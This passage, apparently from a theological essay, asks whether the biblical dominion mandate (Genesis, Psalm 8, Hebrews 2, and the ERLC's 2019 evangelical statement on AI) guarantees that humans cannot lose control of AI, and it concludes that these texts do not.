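Cain's case differs from humanity's in ways that favour the promise reading. In Psalm 8 God causes humans to rule, whereas in Genesis 4 he leaves the ruling to Cain. Sin may also be harder to rule than animals. According to a study note on Bible Gateway, people whom God has not spiritually renewed can rule "the ground and flocks" but cannot finally master sin. So Cain's failure does not show that humans will fail at dominion, but it does show that a person can fail to rule even after God has spoken to him in words that the King James translators put as "thou shalt rule".

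### Thorns, iron chariots and Leviathan

Human rule goes wrong almost from the start of the Bible. After Adam eats from the forbidden tree, God curses the ground because of him (Genesis 3:17–19). It will grow thorns and thistles, and Adam will sweat for his food until he dies and returns to the ground. Phillips describes this as nature rebelling against humans much as humans had rebelled against God.

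Genesis 9:1–7 is less clear than people who read dominion as a task sometimes suggest. After the flood, God blesses Noah and his sons in nearly the same words as in Genesis 1:28, telling them to be fruitful, multiply and fill the earth. But in the Hebrew he leaves out "subdue" and "rule". He says that the animals will fear humans, that he has delivered them into human hands, and that humans may now eat them. Phillips reads this as reaffirming dominion and does not discuss the missing verbs.

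The differences between the blessings in Genesis 1 and Genesis 9 probably don't prove much. Genesis 9:2 says the animals are delivered into human hands. Elsewhere in the Bible, God delivers defeated armies into people's hands, so the verse hardly seems to reduce human power over animals. The Septuagint also includes a command to have dominion over the earth in Genesis 9:1, which the standard Hebrew text lacks. Its translator either had a different Hebrew text or noticed the omission and filled it in.

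Leviticus 26 is much better evidence for the task reading. God tells the Israelites that if they keep his laws, he will make them fruitful and multiply them (26:9), which echoes Genesis 1:28, and will rid the land of dangerous animals (26:6). If they disobey, their enemies will rule over them (26:17), where the verb for "rule" is *radah*. He also threatens to send wild animals to kill their children and cattle (26:22). The Israelites' safety from animals, as well as from other nations, depends on whether they obey.

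The history of the promised land is an even closer parallel to the reassuring argument, because it starts with a gift from God. Before the Israelites cross the Jordan, God tells their leader Joshua that he has already given them every place their feet will tread (Joshua 1:3). The Hebrew verb for "given" is in the perfect, like the verb in David's "you have put all things under his feet". By Joshua 18:1 the land lies "subdued" (*kabash*) before them. But two verses later, Joshua asks seven of the tribes how long they will put off taking possession of it.

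Judges opens with a list of peoples whom the Israelites did not drive out. The tribe of Manasseh left the Canaanites in Beth-shean and Megiddo, and Ephraim left them in Gezer. Joshua had told both tribes, "you shall drive out the Canaanites, though they have chariots of iron" (Joshua 17:18), using a verb form like the one God used to Cain. Judges says that God was with the tribe of Judah, who took the hills but could not drive out the people of the plain, because they had iron chariots (Judges 1:19). God's gift of the land and his presence did not make up for the other side's better equipment, at least on that occasion. An angel later blames the Israelites' disobedience (Judges 2:1–3).

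In Joshua, "subdue" involves killing or expelling the inhabitants, so few modern readers will regret that the task was left incomplete. A defender of the promise reading might add that Israel eventually received God's gift, because Solomon ruled the whole region (1 Kings 4:24, which uses *radah*). But by the Bible's own chronology that took about four hundred years, and the Babylonians later conquered Judah and destroyed Jerusalem.

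Leviathan, the sea monster that Job cannot hook or tame, differs from the other cases because nobody has failed at anything. God is evidently proud of the creature and calls it "king over all the children of pride" (Job 41:34). If God ordered humans to rule everything in the sea, either the order went beyond their ability or it never covered every creature in the same way. God is using Leviathan to teach Job about the limits of human power. Many commentators think Leviathan is a crocodile, and people now farm crocodiles, so one could object that Job merely lacked the tools. But it would be odd if God's lesson held only until people had better ones.

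### Does the office outlast the people who fail at it?

A defender of the promise reading can accept nearly all of this. They can reply that Cain was one man and Israel one nation, but God gave dominion to humanity, which can keep it through any number of bad generations, just as a monarchy can survive a run of bad kings. Phillips offers some support, writing that the mandate is "still in effect" despite the Fall and the curse. Adam goes on tilling the ground even under the curse. Leviticus 26 ends similarly, with God saying that he will not break his covenant with the Israelites even when they are in their enemies' land (26:44).

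The defender can also point out that in Leviticus and Judges the Israelites lose to other humans. Humans still ruled the earth when Babylon ruled Jerusalem, so these passages cannot show that God would let something other than humans take over.

If this reply is right, humans never lose their right to rule, and no machine could acquire it by being smarter than they are. But Leviticus 26:44 also shows that this right guarantees little in practice, because the covenant stands even while its people live under someone else's power.

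In this reply, the defender also concedes that whole generations can fail, and people who worry about AI mostly worry about their own generation or their children's. Israel got further chances because its defeats were reversible. If one generation lost control of AI systems and later generations could not regain it, the office might still belong to humanity, but nobody would be able to exercise it. To rule this out, the defender needs a promise that no failure will be permanent, and Genesis 1:28 does not contain one. Soon after blessing Noah, God promises that a flood will never again destroy all life (Genesis 9:11), but he makes no comparable promise about dominion.

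Humans have also lost to a nonhuman. Phillips describes the Fall as humanity submitting to a creature, the snake. God had told Adam and Eve to rule every living thing that moved on the ground, and one of those living things persuaded them to disobey him. They were the entire human race at the time, so all of humanity failed, not just a few individuals. Christians have usually identified the snake with Satan, so it may not count as an ordinary animal, but in Christian belief Satan is a creature too.

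### Task readers on AI

Many Christians who write about AI treat dominion as a task, though they differ about what doing it badly would look like. The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et nova* (2025), starts from the calling to "till" and "keep" the earth and treats human intelligence as a gift to use responsibly in looking after creation. Lopez, in *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence*, quotes Pope Leo XIV calling for moral and spiritual discernment to ensure that "it will always be human intelligence" that guides technical innovation. Leo presents this human guidance as something for people to bring about.

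Barresi applies Genesis 2:15 to managers. Adam had to tend and keep a garden, so leaders have to govern and constrain the AI systems in their organisations, and resist advertisers who tell them to "stop hiring humans".

Isaac Willour sees neglect as the main danger. The subtitle of his WORLD article, *A reflexive fear of AI doesn’t serve Christ*, is a call for Christians to "obey the dominion mandate" by using AI for good, and his examples include translating the Bible and fighting child pornography. On this view, a Christian who refused to use AI would be failing at dominion even if humans kept full control of every machine.

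George Pitcher, a columnist for the British magazine Premier Christianity, suggests that people could fail badly enough to destroy themselves. Writing after some 350 AI experts had warned of human extinction, he says that "It'll never take over from humans" sounds complacent. He argues that AI does not need to take over, because it could do enough damage in the wrong human hands. The reassurance that imperfect humans cannot defeat a perfect God is beginning to sound complacent to him too. God, he writes, may be capable of letting humanity "in its free will, destroy itself" and then starting again from nothing.

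Pitcher argues from free will and never mentions the dominion mandate, but if he is right, the mandate cannot be a promise that human rule will last. Other Christians have reason to think he goes too far. Paul expects some believers to be alive when Christ returns (1 Thessalonians 4:15–17), which is hard to reconcile with human extinction before then. But a few survivors at the end would not prevent "the unimaginable suffering that could be unleashed along the way", which also worries Pitcher.

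## Hebrews 2:8 and the rule not yet seen

Hebrews 2:5–9 quotes David's line in Psalm 8 about God putting all things under human feet and stresses that "all" leaves nothing out. It then acknowledges that nobody sees this yet, but says that people do see Jesus. Many Christians find in this passage a view between the promise reading and the task reading. On this "fulfilled-in-Christ reading", human rule is secure in Jesus now but becomes visible for the rest of humanity only in the world to come.

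Nobody knows who wrote Hebrews. The writer used Greek, probably in the first century, and addressed Christians who had endured public abuse, prison and the loss of their property (10:32–34). They can hardly have felt that everything was under their feet (2:8).

### The argument step by step

In chapter 1 the writer argues that Jesus, the Son of God, ranks above the angels. His last piece of evidence is Psalm 110:1, where God tells a king to sit at his right hand until God has made the king's enemies a footstool. After a short warning, the writer says in 2:5 that God has not put "the world to come" under angels.

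The NET translators, in Biblia's *Hebrews 2:5–9*, say the Greek word for "world" here means the inhabited earth, with its people and their civilizations. Commentators disagree about when this world begins. SIL's notes for translators connect it with Jesus's return, and Ligonier (2020), a devotional from an American teaching ministry, identifies it with the new heaven and earth of Revelation 21. But *Matthew Henry's Commentary*, an English work of the early eighteenth century, takes it to be the state of the Christian church, which would mean it has already begun.

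In *Commentary on Hebrews 2*, from the Driver, Plummer and Briggs series, James Moffatt sees a hint in the verse that angels control the present world. Some Jews of the period believed that God had set a guardian angel over each of the other nations, and they found support in the Greek version of Deuteronomy 32:8. If the writer of Hebrews agreed, he thought that powerful nonhuman beings already had considerable influence over the world, and he saw no conflict between this and Genesis.

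Hebrews next quotes Psalm 8:4–6, introducing it with the odd phrase "someone testified somewhere". Cole (2024), in *‘Somewhere Someone Testified’*, argues that the writer had not forgotten where the words came from. By leaving out David's name and the place, the writer detaches the psalm from any one period, so that what it says about humanity applies to both the present world and the coming one. The quotation also stops just before David's list of sheep, cattle, birds and fish, which makes it slightly easier to include machines in "all things".

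The writer then reasons from the quotation that if God subjected all things, God left nothing out. John Calvin's commentary, in CCEL's *Hebrews 2:5-9*, mentions readers who thought this claimed too much, since David goes on to name only animals. Calvin replies that the animals are examples.

The writer then admits in verse 8, "At present, we do not yet see everything in subjection to him." According to SIL, "see" here means "experience", so the writer is not saying that humans have control that they cannot see. In Crossway's *What Hebrews 2 Reveals About Psalm 8*, Daniel Stevens lists things that are plainly not subject to us, such as disease, accidents, natural disasters, enemies and our own bodies.

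The Jewish writer of 2 Esdras 6, who may have lived in the same century as the writer of Hebrews, was troubled by much the same problem. Guthrie and Quinn (2006), in *A Discourse Analysis of the Use of Psalm 8:4–6*, point to this chapter, which describes God making Adam ruler over everything he had created. The writer then asks God why, if he made the world for his people, they do not possess it and other nations are devouring them. He was complaining about empires, but like the writer of Hebrews he assumed that God's gift to Adam could be real despite a serious loss of control.

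Hebrews 2:9 answers, "but we see Jesus", whom God made lower than the angels for a little while and has now crowned with glory and honour because he suffered death. This is a surprising reply to a doubt about whether humans rule everything, because it points to one man, whom the Romans executed. But Hebrews 2:10 adds that God is bringing "many sons to glory" through him, so the writer evidently expects others to follow.

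### Angels, a little while and a missing line

Hebrews quotes Psalm 8 from the Septuagint, and its argument depends on the Greek wording. In the Hebrew psalm, God makes humans a little lower than *elohim*, a word that can mean God, gods or heavenly beings. The Greek translators chose "angels", which suits Hebrews because its previous chapter is about angels.

The Greek phrase for "a little", *brachy ti*, can refer to degree or to time. David meant degree. In his psalm humans are only slightly below the heavenly beings, and Moffatt says the crown is David's proof of how slight the difference is. David's humans are therefore lower and crowned at the same time. Hebrews takes the phrase to mean "for a little while", which turns David's description into a story in which humans are first lowered and later crowned. According to Hebrews, most of humanity has not yet been crowned.

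Calvin knew about the difference and was not much bothered by it. He thought the writer was alluding to David's words more than explaining them. An editor's note in the same edition rejects "for a little while" altogether, on the ground that Christ still has the human nature he took on.

Compton argues in *Made Lower than Angels* that the writer believed humans were originally above the angels, and that God made them lower when they sinned. On this account humanity lost its superiority to angels, its glory and its dominion together, and Jesus's death wins all of them back. Compton admits that this is a minority position. His argument that the passage treats dominion as something lost is fairly strong even without the claim about angels. The writer says that Jesus received his crown because he died, and that he died for everyone. If nothing had gone wrong with human rule, it is hard to see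 why restoring it would take a death.

Some Bibles omit a line from the quotation of Psalm 8 in Hebrews 2. Between the lines about God crowning humans and putting everything under their feet, the psalm says that he set them over the works of his hands. Many manuscripts of Hebrews include this line, among them Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Alexandrinus, two of the most important. A papyrus from about the year 200 and the fourth-century Codex Vaticanus leave it out. The NET translators think scribes added it, because scribes routinely adjusted New Testament quotations to match the Septuagint. SIL also recommends the shorter text.

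If the shorter text is original, the writer left the line out. Moffatt suggests he did so because it would have seemed to put humans in charge of the heavens, which 1:10 has already called the work of the Son's hands. The omission makes little difference to the question about AI, since "all things" covers whatever the missing line covers. But the line most resembles the first premise of the reassuring argument, that God gave humans dominion, and the writer of Hebrews probably did not quote it.

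### Who is "him"?

Talbert (2014) recounts in *Christ Is Supreme Because He Is Man (Hebrews 2:5–9)* that he could not answer when his daughter asked whether the psalm quoted in Hebrews refers to man or to Christ. Scholars have not settled the question either. The Greek pronoun in "we do not yet see everything in subjection to him" is masculine singular and could refer back to "man", meaning the human race, or forward to Jesus.

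Translators into English often have to choose. BibleRef's *Hebrews 2:8* and Bible Gateway's *Hebrews 2:8* collect their versions of the verse, which include these:

| Version | What people do not see at present | Whose rule it is |
|---|---|---|
| English Standard Version (ESV) | "everything in subjection to him" | Left open |
| New International Version (NIV, 2011) | "everything subject to them" | Humanity's |
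| New Living Translation (NLT) | "all things put under their authority" | Humanity's |
| Contemporary English Version | "it all under our control" | Humanity's |
| Good News Translation | "human beings ruling over all things" | Humanity's |
| God's Word | "everything under his Son's control" | Christ's |

People who think the verse is about Christ dislike plural translations. Joslin (2009), in *"Son of Man" or "Human Beings"?*, objects that "them" makes his interpretation very hard for an English reader to see, even though the Greek allows it. Working Preacher's *Nineteenth Sunday after Pentecost* makes a similar complaint about the New Revised Standard Version, which has "mortals" where the Greek has "son of man", a phrase Jesus uses for himself in the Gospels. They have a point, although the translation "his Son's control" hides the reading about humanity at least as badly.

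#### Humanity

Moffatt thinks that "him" is man and that the writer is conceding a fact. Human nature is not crowned at present, he says, and could hardly be while the fear of death enslaves it (2:15). Craig Blomberg, whom Joslin is arguing against, agrees that the psalm is about humanity here. So does Paul Ellingworth, who said that nearly all commentators share this view, according to the online Bible study JesusWalk. Guthrie and Quinn describe scholars as more divided.

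Compton's best argument is about word order. The writer says we do not see everything subject to *him*, but we do see *Jesus*. If both words referred to Jesus, one would expect the name to come before the pronoun. As written, the sentence sounds like a contrast between humanity and one member of it.

If this reading is right, the writer of Hebrews concedes that human rule is incomplete. The Victorian commentary that Bishop Charles Ellicott edited, which appears in Bible Hub's *Hebrews 2:8*, says that God left nothing outside human rule "in the divine purpose", but that the purpose "is not yet fulfilled". The writer of Hebrews believed the psalm's line "You have put all things under his feet" and still thought that some things were out of human control, so he seems to rule out using it to show that humans cannot lose control of AI.

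Hebrews 2:8 does not say which things are still outside human control. Some things were already under it, since people in the first century controlled their sheep and oxen. So the verse removes a reason for thinking that humans can't lose control of AI, but it doesn't predict that they will.

#### Christ

Guthrie and Quinn argue that the writer has Christ in mind from verse 5 onwards. They start from Psalm 110, which he has just quoted. There God will put the king's enemies under his feet at some future time, but in Psalm 8 God has already put all things there, so the psalms seem to conflict if both are about Christ. Guthrie and Quinn think the writer is using a rabbinic technique called "dispelling confusion", in which a teacher sets out an apparent contradiction between two passages and resolves it. On their reading, he resolves this one by explaining that Christ's authority is already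 complete, as in Psalm 8, but that its full effects are still to come, as in Psalm 110.

They add that the writer nearly always uses "son" in the singular for Christ, and that he applies the lines about being lowered and crowned to Jesus by name in verse 9. They think it would be odd if he meant someone else by the rest of such a short quotation.

Maston's *What is Man?* (2021) finds three stages in the psalm and says that Jesus's life follows all three, but that the writer of Hebrews applies only two to believers in 2:10–18. Judging by the order of the quotation, the third stage is the subjection of all things. If so, the passage offers ordinary believers suffering and glory but no promise that they will rule.

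A few scholars think that Psalm 8 itself, apart from its use in Hebrews, describes a particular figure rather than humanity in general. Retief (2014), in *A Messianic Reading of Psalm 8*, proposes that the psalm is about the Messiah. *Psalm 8: What Is Israel's King that You Remember Him?* favors reading it as about Israel's king but accepts that the usual interpretation is legitimate. If either reading is correct, Psalm 8 is much weaker support than it first appears for the argument that the dominion mandate guarantees human control over AI.

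On the Christ reading, Hebrews 2:8 is about Christ's control over everything, so it is not direct evidence about human control over AI. Ligonier's *All Things Under Christ* (2004) maintains that he is already fully in control and that people miss this because they see only from an earthly perspective. A Christian may find great comfort in this belief about who governs the universe, but it was presumably just as true during the Black Death, so it does not rule out disasters for humans.

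Christians believe that Jesus is still human, so if he controls everything, a human being controls AI. In that sense, the conclusion of the reassuring argument would be true. But people want to know whether the engineers, officials and users who deal with an AI system will be able to correct it or switch it off, and they cannot learn that from one human being's rule at God's right hand.

#### Humanity in Christ

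The third answer combines the other two. Stevens insists that "him" refers to humanity and warns readers against deciding that the psalm "was never actually about us". But he also thinks that Jesus, as a man, now sits where humanity should sit and took that place on behalf of others. Stevens writes that "a day is coming" when the psalm will be true of "all redeemed humanity in Christ". In Cole's similar view, Hebrews presents the psalm as an account of humanity and then shows Jesus fulfilling it, which he can do only because he became human. SIL recommends that translators leave room for both humanity and the Messiah.

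Calvin reaches much the same conclusion by a harsher argument. He says that God gave humans the world to rule, and that they lost it through Adam's disobedience. They still use many things but have no right to them, so whatever Adam's descendants possess counts as "a robbery". He thinks God left signs of this loss in nature. Wild animals attack us, the soil yields less than we hope, and among the creatures that ought to obey, "some never obey us, others can hardly be trained to submit". Christ recovers the right, and people share in it through union with him.

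On Calvin's account, humanity as a whole has already lost the right to rule through its own failure, and only believers get it back. If he is correct, being human is not enough to have the right, and many of the people who build and run AI systems would not have it. Most Christians today would probably find that view too severe, and von Rad's picture of the king's statue does not require it.

The Victorian preacher Alexander Maclaren, whose sermon on the verse is also on Bible Hub, calls Christ the "pledge of man's dominion". He grants that people can tame animals, make machinery and send messages by electricity, but says this is not what David meant, because people become attached to such things and end up serving them: "We do not possess them, they possess us." Maclaren was thinking mainly of money and comfort, but by his definition a society could have an off switch for every machine it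 owned and still not have dominion.

Of the three answers, humanity in Christ seems most likely to be what the writer meant. The contrast between "him" and "Jesus" suggests that "him" means humanity, and the "many sons" of verse 10 suggest that what happened to Jesus is supposed to happen to other people. Guthrie and Quinn are surely right that the writer is still thinking of Psalm 110, but he could have had both psalms in mind and still been talking about humans.

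For AI, this means that human rule is assured but will be visible only in the world to come. The choice among the three answers matters less than the long scholarly dispute suggests, because none of them gives humans effective control of everything now.

### The last enemy

Paul uses the same line of Psalm 8 in 1 Corinthians 15:24–28, where he explains why Christians who have died will rise again. He writes that Christ must reign until God has put all Christ's enemies under his feet, and that "the last enemy" is death. He supports this by quoting the psalm's line that God put all things under "his" feet, meaning Christ's. He adds that "all things" obviously does not include God, who put them there. At the end, Christ hands the kingdom to God the Father.

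Ephesians 1:20–22 also uses Psalm 8 alongside an allusion to Psalm 110. It emphasizes that God has already raised Christ, seated him at his right hand far above every power, and "put all things under his feet". This letter places Christ's victory in the past, while another places it partly in the future. A note in the *New American Bible* suggests that applying Psalm 8 to Christ was a common early Christian tradition, which the writer of Hebrews probably inherited.

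Goulder (2001), in *Psalm 8 and the Son of Man*, thinks early Christians used the psalm to explain why Jesus had risen but his followers were still dying and had not been raised. On their reading, everything would become subject to Jesus in time, but death was evidently taking longer than the rest.

A Christian who accepts Ephesians believes that God has placed Christ above every power, but she also knows that everyone she has met will die and that no human being controls death. If death can be under Christ's feet while people still die, a badly designed AI system could be under his feet too and still do enormous harm.

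Paul calls death the *last* enemy, so if hostile machines count as enemies in his sense, Christ will subdue them before death. But Paul doesn't say when. Even if Christ subdues most of these enemies before he returns, as postmillennialists expect, machines could be second to last and remain in charge for a very long time.

### Does "not yet" mean "eventually"?

People usually say "not yet" about things they expect to happen. The Bible Says' *Hebrews 2:5-8 meaning* calls the word "vital" and finds in it an "amazing promise" that God will restore humanity as the ruler of the world. Compton argues from the Greek that if the writer had only wanted to say that humans no longer have dominion, he would have used *eti*, "still", as in "we do not still see", instead of *oupō*, "not yet". So perhaps Hebrews 2:8 does guarantee human dominion, and AI could at most postpone its fulfilment.

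The word *oupō* ("not yet") can't by itself prove that this rule will come. The writer uses it again in 12:4, where he tells his readers that they have not yet resisted sin to the point of shedding their blood, and he is presumably not promising that they will. Moffatt notes that the Greek in 2:8 could be read as "in no way", though he thinks "not yet" is more natural. The promise is also hard to find in the NIV, where the "yet" in "Yet at present we do not see" means "but".

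The context is much better evidence. The writer says in verse 5 that he is talking about the world to come, and in verse 10 that God is bringing many people to glory, so he clearly expects human rule to be restored. This promise supports the second premise of the reassuring argument, that what God gives cannot fail, more than anything in Genesis does. The argument still depends on what exactly God has promised, who will receive it and when.

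On Compton's reading, humans lost their dominion at the Fall, and on Calvin's, they lost even the right to it. Both readings take the passage as God's promise to restore what humans lost, so neither supports treating it as an assurance that humans will never lose control.

The people who will receive this rule are also a smaller group than the "humans" in the argument about AI. Stevens says it is for redeemed humanity, and The Bible Says reserves it for a narrower group, believers who follow Jesus in his suffering. Christians who expect God to save everyone would include the whole human race, but even they would not expect him to give dominion to any present government or to an AI company's safety team.

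Verse 5 places the promised rule in the world to come. A defender of the promise reading could argue that some of it is available now. Guthrie and Quinn say that Christians already take part in the coming world to some extent, since the writer describes people who have tasted its powers (6:5), and Matthew Henry interprets that world as already present in the church. The defender may be right, but the letter's first readers belonged to the church and had as much claim as anyone to a first taste of the world to come, yet they lost their property in their early days as Christians.

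If Hebrews is true, machines cannot rule redeemed humanity forever, because Christ will eventually bring his people to glory. But God would end the machines' rule by bringing in a new world, so the promise does not guarantee that humans will keep control in this one. The writer also sets no limit on how long the wait can last. More than nineteen hundred years have passed since he wrote "not yet", and if Compton is right about the angels, the "little while" in verse 7 has been going on since Adam.

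Hebrews does not expect everyone to live to see the promised rule. Chapter 11 praises a long line of men and women who trusted God. Some of them conquered kingdoms and shut the mouths of lions. Others died by stoning or the sword, or wore animal skins and lived in caves. None of them received what God had promised (11:39), but Hebrews does not treat this as God breaking his word to them.

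## What the Southern Baptist ethics commission's 2019 statement claims

On 11 April 2019, at an event in Washington, a group of American evangelicals released "Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles". The project was led by the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy body of the Southern Baptist Convention, which is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. The signers do not claim that humans cannot lose control of AI, though their statement is one of the most likely places to find church leaders claiming this, because they cite Genesis 1:26–28 and write about dominion and technology in the same sentence. They say that nobody should use technology to take over human dominion. They also say that certain things will never happen, but they do not include losing control of AI among them.

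### Authors and signers

Jason Thacker, then the ERLC's creative director, developed the five-page text with help from experts in theology, technology, law and medicine, according to Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019). He told the launch audience that AI was one of the greatest opportunities for human flourishing in their lifetime and one of the greatest threats to human dignity "that we'll ever face".

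Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) reported about 65 signers on the day the statement was released. By the end of the month, *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (Strode, 2019) reported nearly 70, and the ERLC now says there were over 70. The signers included J. D. Greear, then president of the Southern Baptist Convention; the theologians Wayne Grudem and Richard Mouw; and Jim Daly of the campaigning group Focus on the Family. Tripp Parker, a senior manager at Amazon, was one of the few who worked in technology.

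The full text is Appendix A of the ERLC's *The Work of Our Hands*, a guide to AI that the commission published for churches in 2025. The statement has a short preamble and twelve articles, on subjects including the image of God, medicine, sexuality, work, war and the future of AI. Each article has a paragraph beginning "We affirm", a paragraph beginning "We deny" and a list of Bible references. American evangelicals have used this form since at least 1978, when a group of scholars met in Chicago to defend the inerrancy of the Bible.

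### Rules and predictions

The words "we deny" can introduce a rule ("we deny that AI should...") or a prediction ("we deny that AI will..."), and a hurried reader may not notice the difference. These are the main sentences that bear on human control, with their verbs:

| Place | Verb | What the signers say |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | should | Nobody should use technology "to usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God entrusted to humanity |
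| Article 3 | can or should | Humans neither can nor should cede their moral accountability to AI |
| Article 5 | must | People must deal with AI's biases through "continual human oversight and discretion" |
| Article 10 | must | Lethal action by AI "must employ human oversight or review" |
| Article 11 | should | Nobody should delegate governing authority to AI, however advanced it is |
| Preamble | will | Nothing "will ever supplant the image of God" in humans |
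| Article 12 | will | AI will not usurp God as the Creator of life or gain a worth equal to that of humans |
| Article 12 | will be able | Nothing humans create "will be able to thwart his redemptive plan" or replace them as his image bearers |

Only Article 1 mentions dominion, and it says that technology "should" never be used to "usurp" it. To usurp authority is to take it from its rightful holder, as the Germans who governed Norway during the Second World War did to King Haakon, who was still the lawful king. The wording therefore allows for humans having the right to rule and still losing control.

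The statement also seems to treat dominion as a task. Article 1 says God has "entrusted" dominion to humanity, and Article 2 calls the stewardship of creation a "divine command" and describes the right use of AI as a way of obeying it.

Governments can do what Article 11 forbids, at least in name. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be his minister for public procurement, and the signers would presumably object. Article 10 is a little weaker than it first looks, because the signers ask for human oversight *or* review of lethal action, and a review can take place after an air strike has killed people.

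Article 3 differs from the other articles because it is partly a claim about what is possible, since the signers deny that humans "can or should" cede moral accountability. They explain that God will judge only humans, both for their own actions and for those of their tools. By this reasoning, people can't transfer the blame to AI, but it doesn't follow that they can't transfer control.

People are often responsible for things they do not control. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska while its captain, Joseph Hazelwood, was in his cabin and a junior officer was in charge on the bridge. Hazelwood was still responsible for the ship, and a jury later convicted him of negligently discharging oil. By the same reasoning, a company that lost control of an AI system would be responsible for whatever the system did next. That responsibility gives the company a good reason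 to be careful, but it could still lose control.

In Articles 1, 3 and 11, people do the damage by using a machine to usurp dominion, ceding their responsibilities to it or delegating authority to it. The signers do not discuss an AI system that takes control against everybody's wishes, so they neither forbid it nor say that it can't happen.

### Can people forbid the impossible?

A defender of the reassuring argument could reply that a rule against usurping human dominion doesn't show that anyone could usurp it, since people sometimes forbid attempts at the impossible. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld Pyare Shivpuri's conviction for attempting to deal in illegal drugs, although the powder he was carrying had turned out to be harmless vegetable matter. The signers cite a biblical example under Article 2, Exodus 20:3, where God tells the Israelites to have no other gods, although no Christian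 thinks that another god could take his place. Perhaps in Article 1 the signers are likewise condemning a wicked ambition that is bound to fail.

This is possible, but the wording makes it unlikely. The signers say "usurp or subvert", and someone can subvert an authority merely by weakening it. They also condemn torture, terrorism, coercive uses of data and the suppression of free speech, all of which people actually do.

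Article 12 of the statement uses "usurp" again, saying that no advance in AI "will usurp" God as the Creator of life. That wording treats the usurpation as impossible. The statement could have said the same about human dominion, but it says only that technology "should" not usurp it.

Some of the more than seventy signers may well have believed that humans can't lose their dominion, though probably not all of them did. But the published text does not commit them to that belief, so a Christian who signed it could consistently think that humans might lose control of AI next year.

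### What the signers say will never happen

The ERLC makes more confident predictions in the preamble and Article 12. One is that nothing will "supplant humanity as his image bearers". This is about who bears God's image, and the ERLC is fairly clear that people do not hold that status by being in charge. It is still the prediction most easily mistaken for a promise of control, because "supplant" suggests that something else has taken our place.

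In an article that the ERLC published with the statement, the writer assures readers that nothing can change who they are as image bearers, no matter how advanced AI becomes or "how dependent our society already is on the technology". If the image survives any degree of dependence, it can't guarantee that humans won't become dependent. The writer also mentions humanity's "role" in creation, as well as its status, and someone who thinks that the image consists in ruling might take the promise to cover human rule too. But the 2025 guide denies that human dignity rests on performance, usefulness or "mere capacities". The doctrine is attractive partly because it protects babies and people with dementia. But since even a man in a coma, who controls nothing, bears God's image, the doctrine has no bearing on whether humans can switch off a machine.

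The other prediction, about how history ends, is that nothing humans create can thwart God's plan of redemption. This rules out some outcomes, such as machines preventing Christ's return, but not every disaster. If Christianity is true, many terrible things have happened in the last two thousand years without thwarting the plan.

In the preamble, the signers also write that Christians "must not fear the future or any technological development", the line most likely to give readers the impression that humans will stay in charge. Their reasons are that God is sovereign over history and that nothing will supplant his image in humans. In the next sentence they acknowledge "the potential risks posed by AI if used without wisdom and care".

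The statement says in Article 3 that AI "often mimics or exceeds human ability", and in Article 12 it predicts AI that "will far surpass many human abilities". It clearly doesn't rely on machines staying weak, or on the view that a made thing can never outdo its maker. Article 12 also contains the assurance about image bearers, which is consistent with this prediction if the assurance is about status. If it were about control, one would expect at least a sentence on how people are to control something that far surpasses them.

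The Bible references under the articles suggest the same thing. The signers list Genesis 1:26–28 first under Article 1, but they never cite Psalm 8, although David's "You have put all things under his feet" would have been the obvious verse for a claim that humans already control everything. They also don't cite Hebrews 2, where the writer admits that nobody sees this yet. These omissions are only weak evidence, because the lists are short and the ERLC cites Psalm 8 in the article it published with the statement.

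The last reference under Article 12, Revelation 5:9–10, comes closest to a promise of human rule. In it, heavenly beings praise Christ for buying people from every tribe and nation with his blood, and say that these people will reign on the earth. As in Hebrews, the rulers are the redeemed, and their rule is in the future. One important manuscript, Codex Alexandrinus, has the present tense, "they reign", but that would not help the reassuring argument. The book's first readers were Christians in Roman Asia, where at least one Christian, Antipas, had already died for his faith (Revelation 2:13), so if those readers were reigning, their reign did not include effective control.

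### The critics

The best-known criticism came from Joshua Swamidass in *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence*, published in the Wall Street Journal in May 2019. Swamidass is an evangelical Christian and a scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, where his team uses machine learning to study why drugs become toxic and which kidneys surgeons can safely transplant. He was glad that religious leaders were thinking about AI but found the statement disappointing.

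He complained that almost none of the signers had expertise in AI and that most were fairly conservative American Protestants. He contrasted them with the 2,300 delegates from 150 countries who adopted the Lausanne Covenant, a landmark evangelical statement, in 1974. He also objected to the practical effects of imprecise wording. For example, the signers call informed consent "requisite", but medical researchers can often obtain an ethical waiver, and he feared that the rule would obstruct lifesaving research.

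Swamidass also had trouble telling the statement's rules from its predictions. The signers say that God alone has the power to create life. He couldn't tell whether this made artificial minds "impossible or immoral", and asked why the signers didn't encourage scientists to investigate. The verb suggests they meant impossible, since they say that no advance in AI "will" usurp God as Creator. But they don't say whether an artificial mind would count as life. That question matters less for control than for theology, since an AI system could presumably escape human control without being alive, as a forest fire does.

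His other example was a self-driving car that must decide whether to swerve dangerously to avoid a pedestrian. He thought the signers might be opposing any machine that makes such a choice. Jonathan Bartlett, a software engineer, replied in Mind Matters' *A Critic of the Evangelical Statement on AI Misunderstands the Issues* (2019) that the signers were talking about who is responsible. Bartlett argued that the people who build the car make its decisions in advance and remain responsible even if they leave the details to "massive quantities of data".

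Bartlett seems to be right about what the signers meant. He also thinks they "said almost nothing about AI technology", because their subject was the basic nature of humans and machines, which technical progress does not affect. But his defence offers little support to anyone who hopes the statement guarantees control, because in his example humans keep all the responsibility while no human is driving the car.

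Other readers had milder objections. Parker, who had reviewed a draft and signed the statement, told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. He had a point, since the signers mention the Fall only briefly, in Articles 2 and 4, and connect it with human innovation only in Article 2. The Presbyterian pastor Christopher Benek thought the signers were short-sighted about unemployment. In The Christian Post's *Evangelicals unveil statement on artificial intelligence, say the Church needs to engage*, he warned that automation could cut church giving enough to halve the number of American churches within a decade.

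None of these critics accused the signers of promising that humans would stay in control. Swamidass could easily have criticized such a promise, since he already thought the signers knew too little about AI.

### The ERLC's own assessment

In the ERLC's *Nine months later*, Thacker counted more than 80 mentions of the statement in major media outlets and said that professors at both religious and secular universities had assigned it to their students. He accepted that it did not address every issue directly and said this was to keep it concise. He answered the complaint that it was theologically narrow by saying this was intentional, since the ERLC was adding its own perspective and not speaking for all evangelicals.

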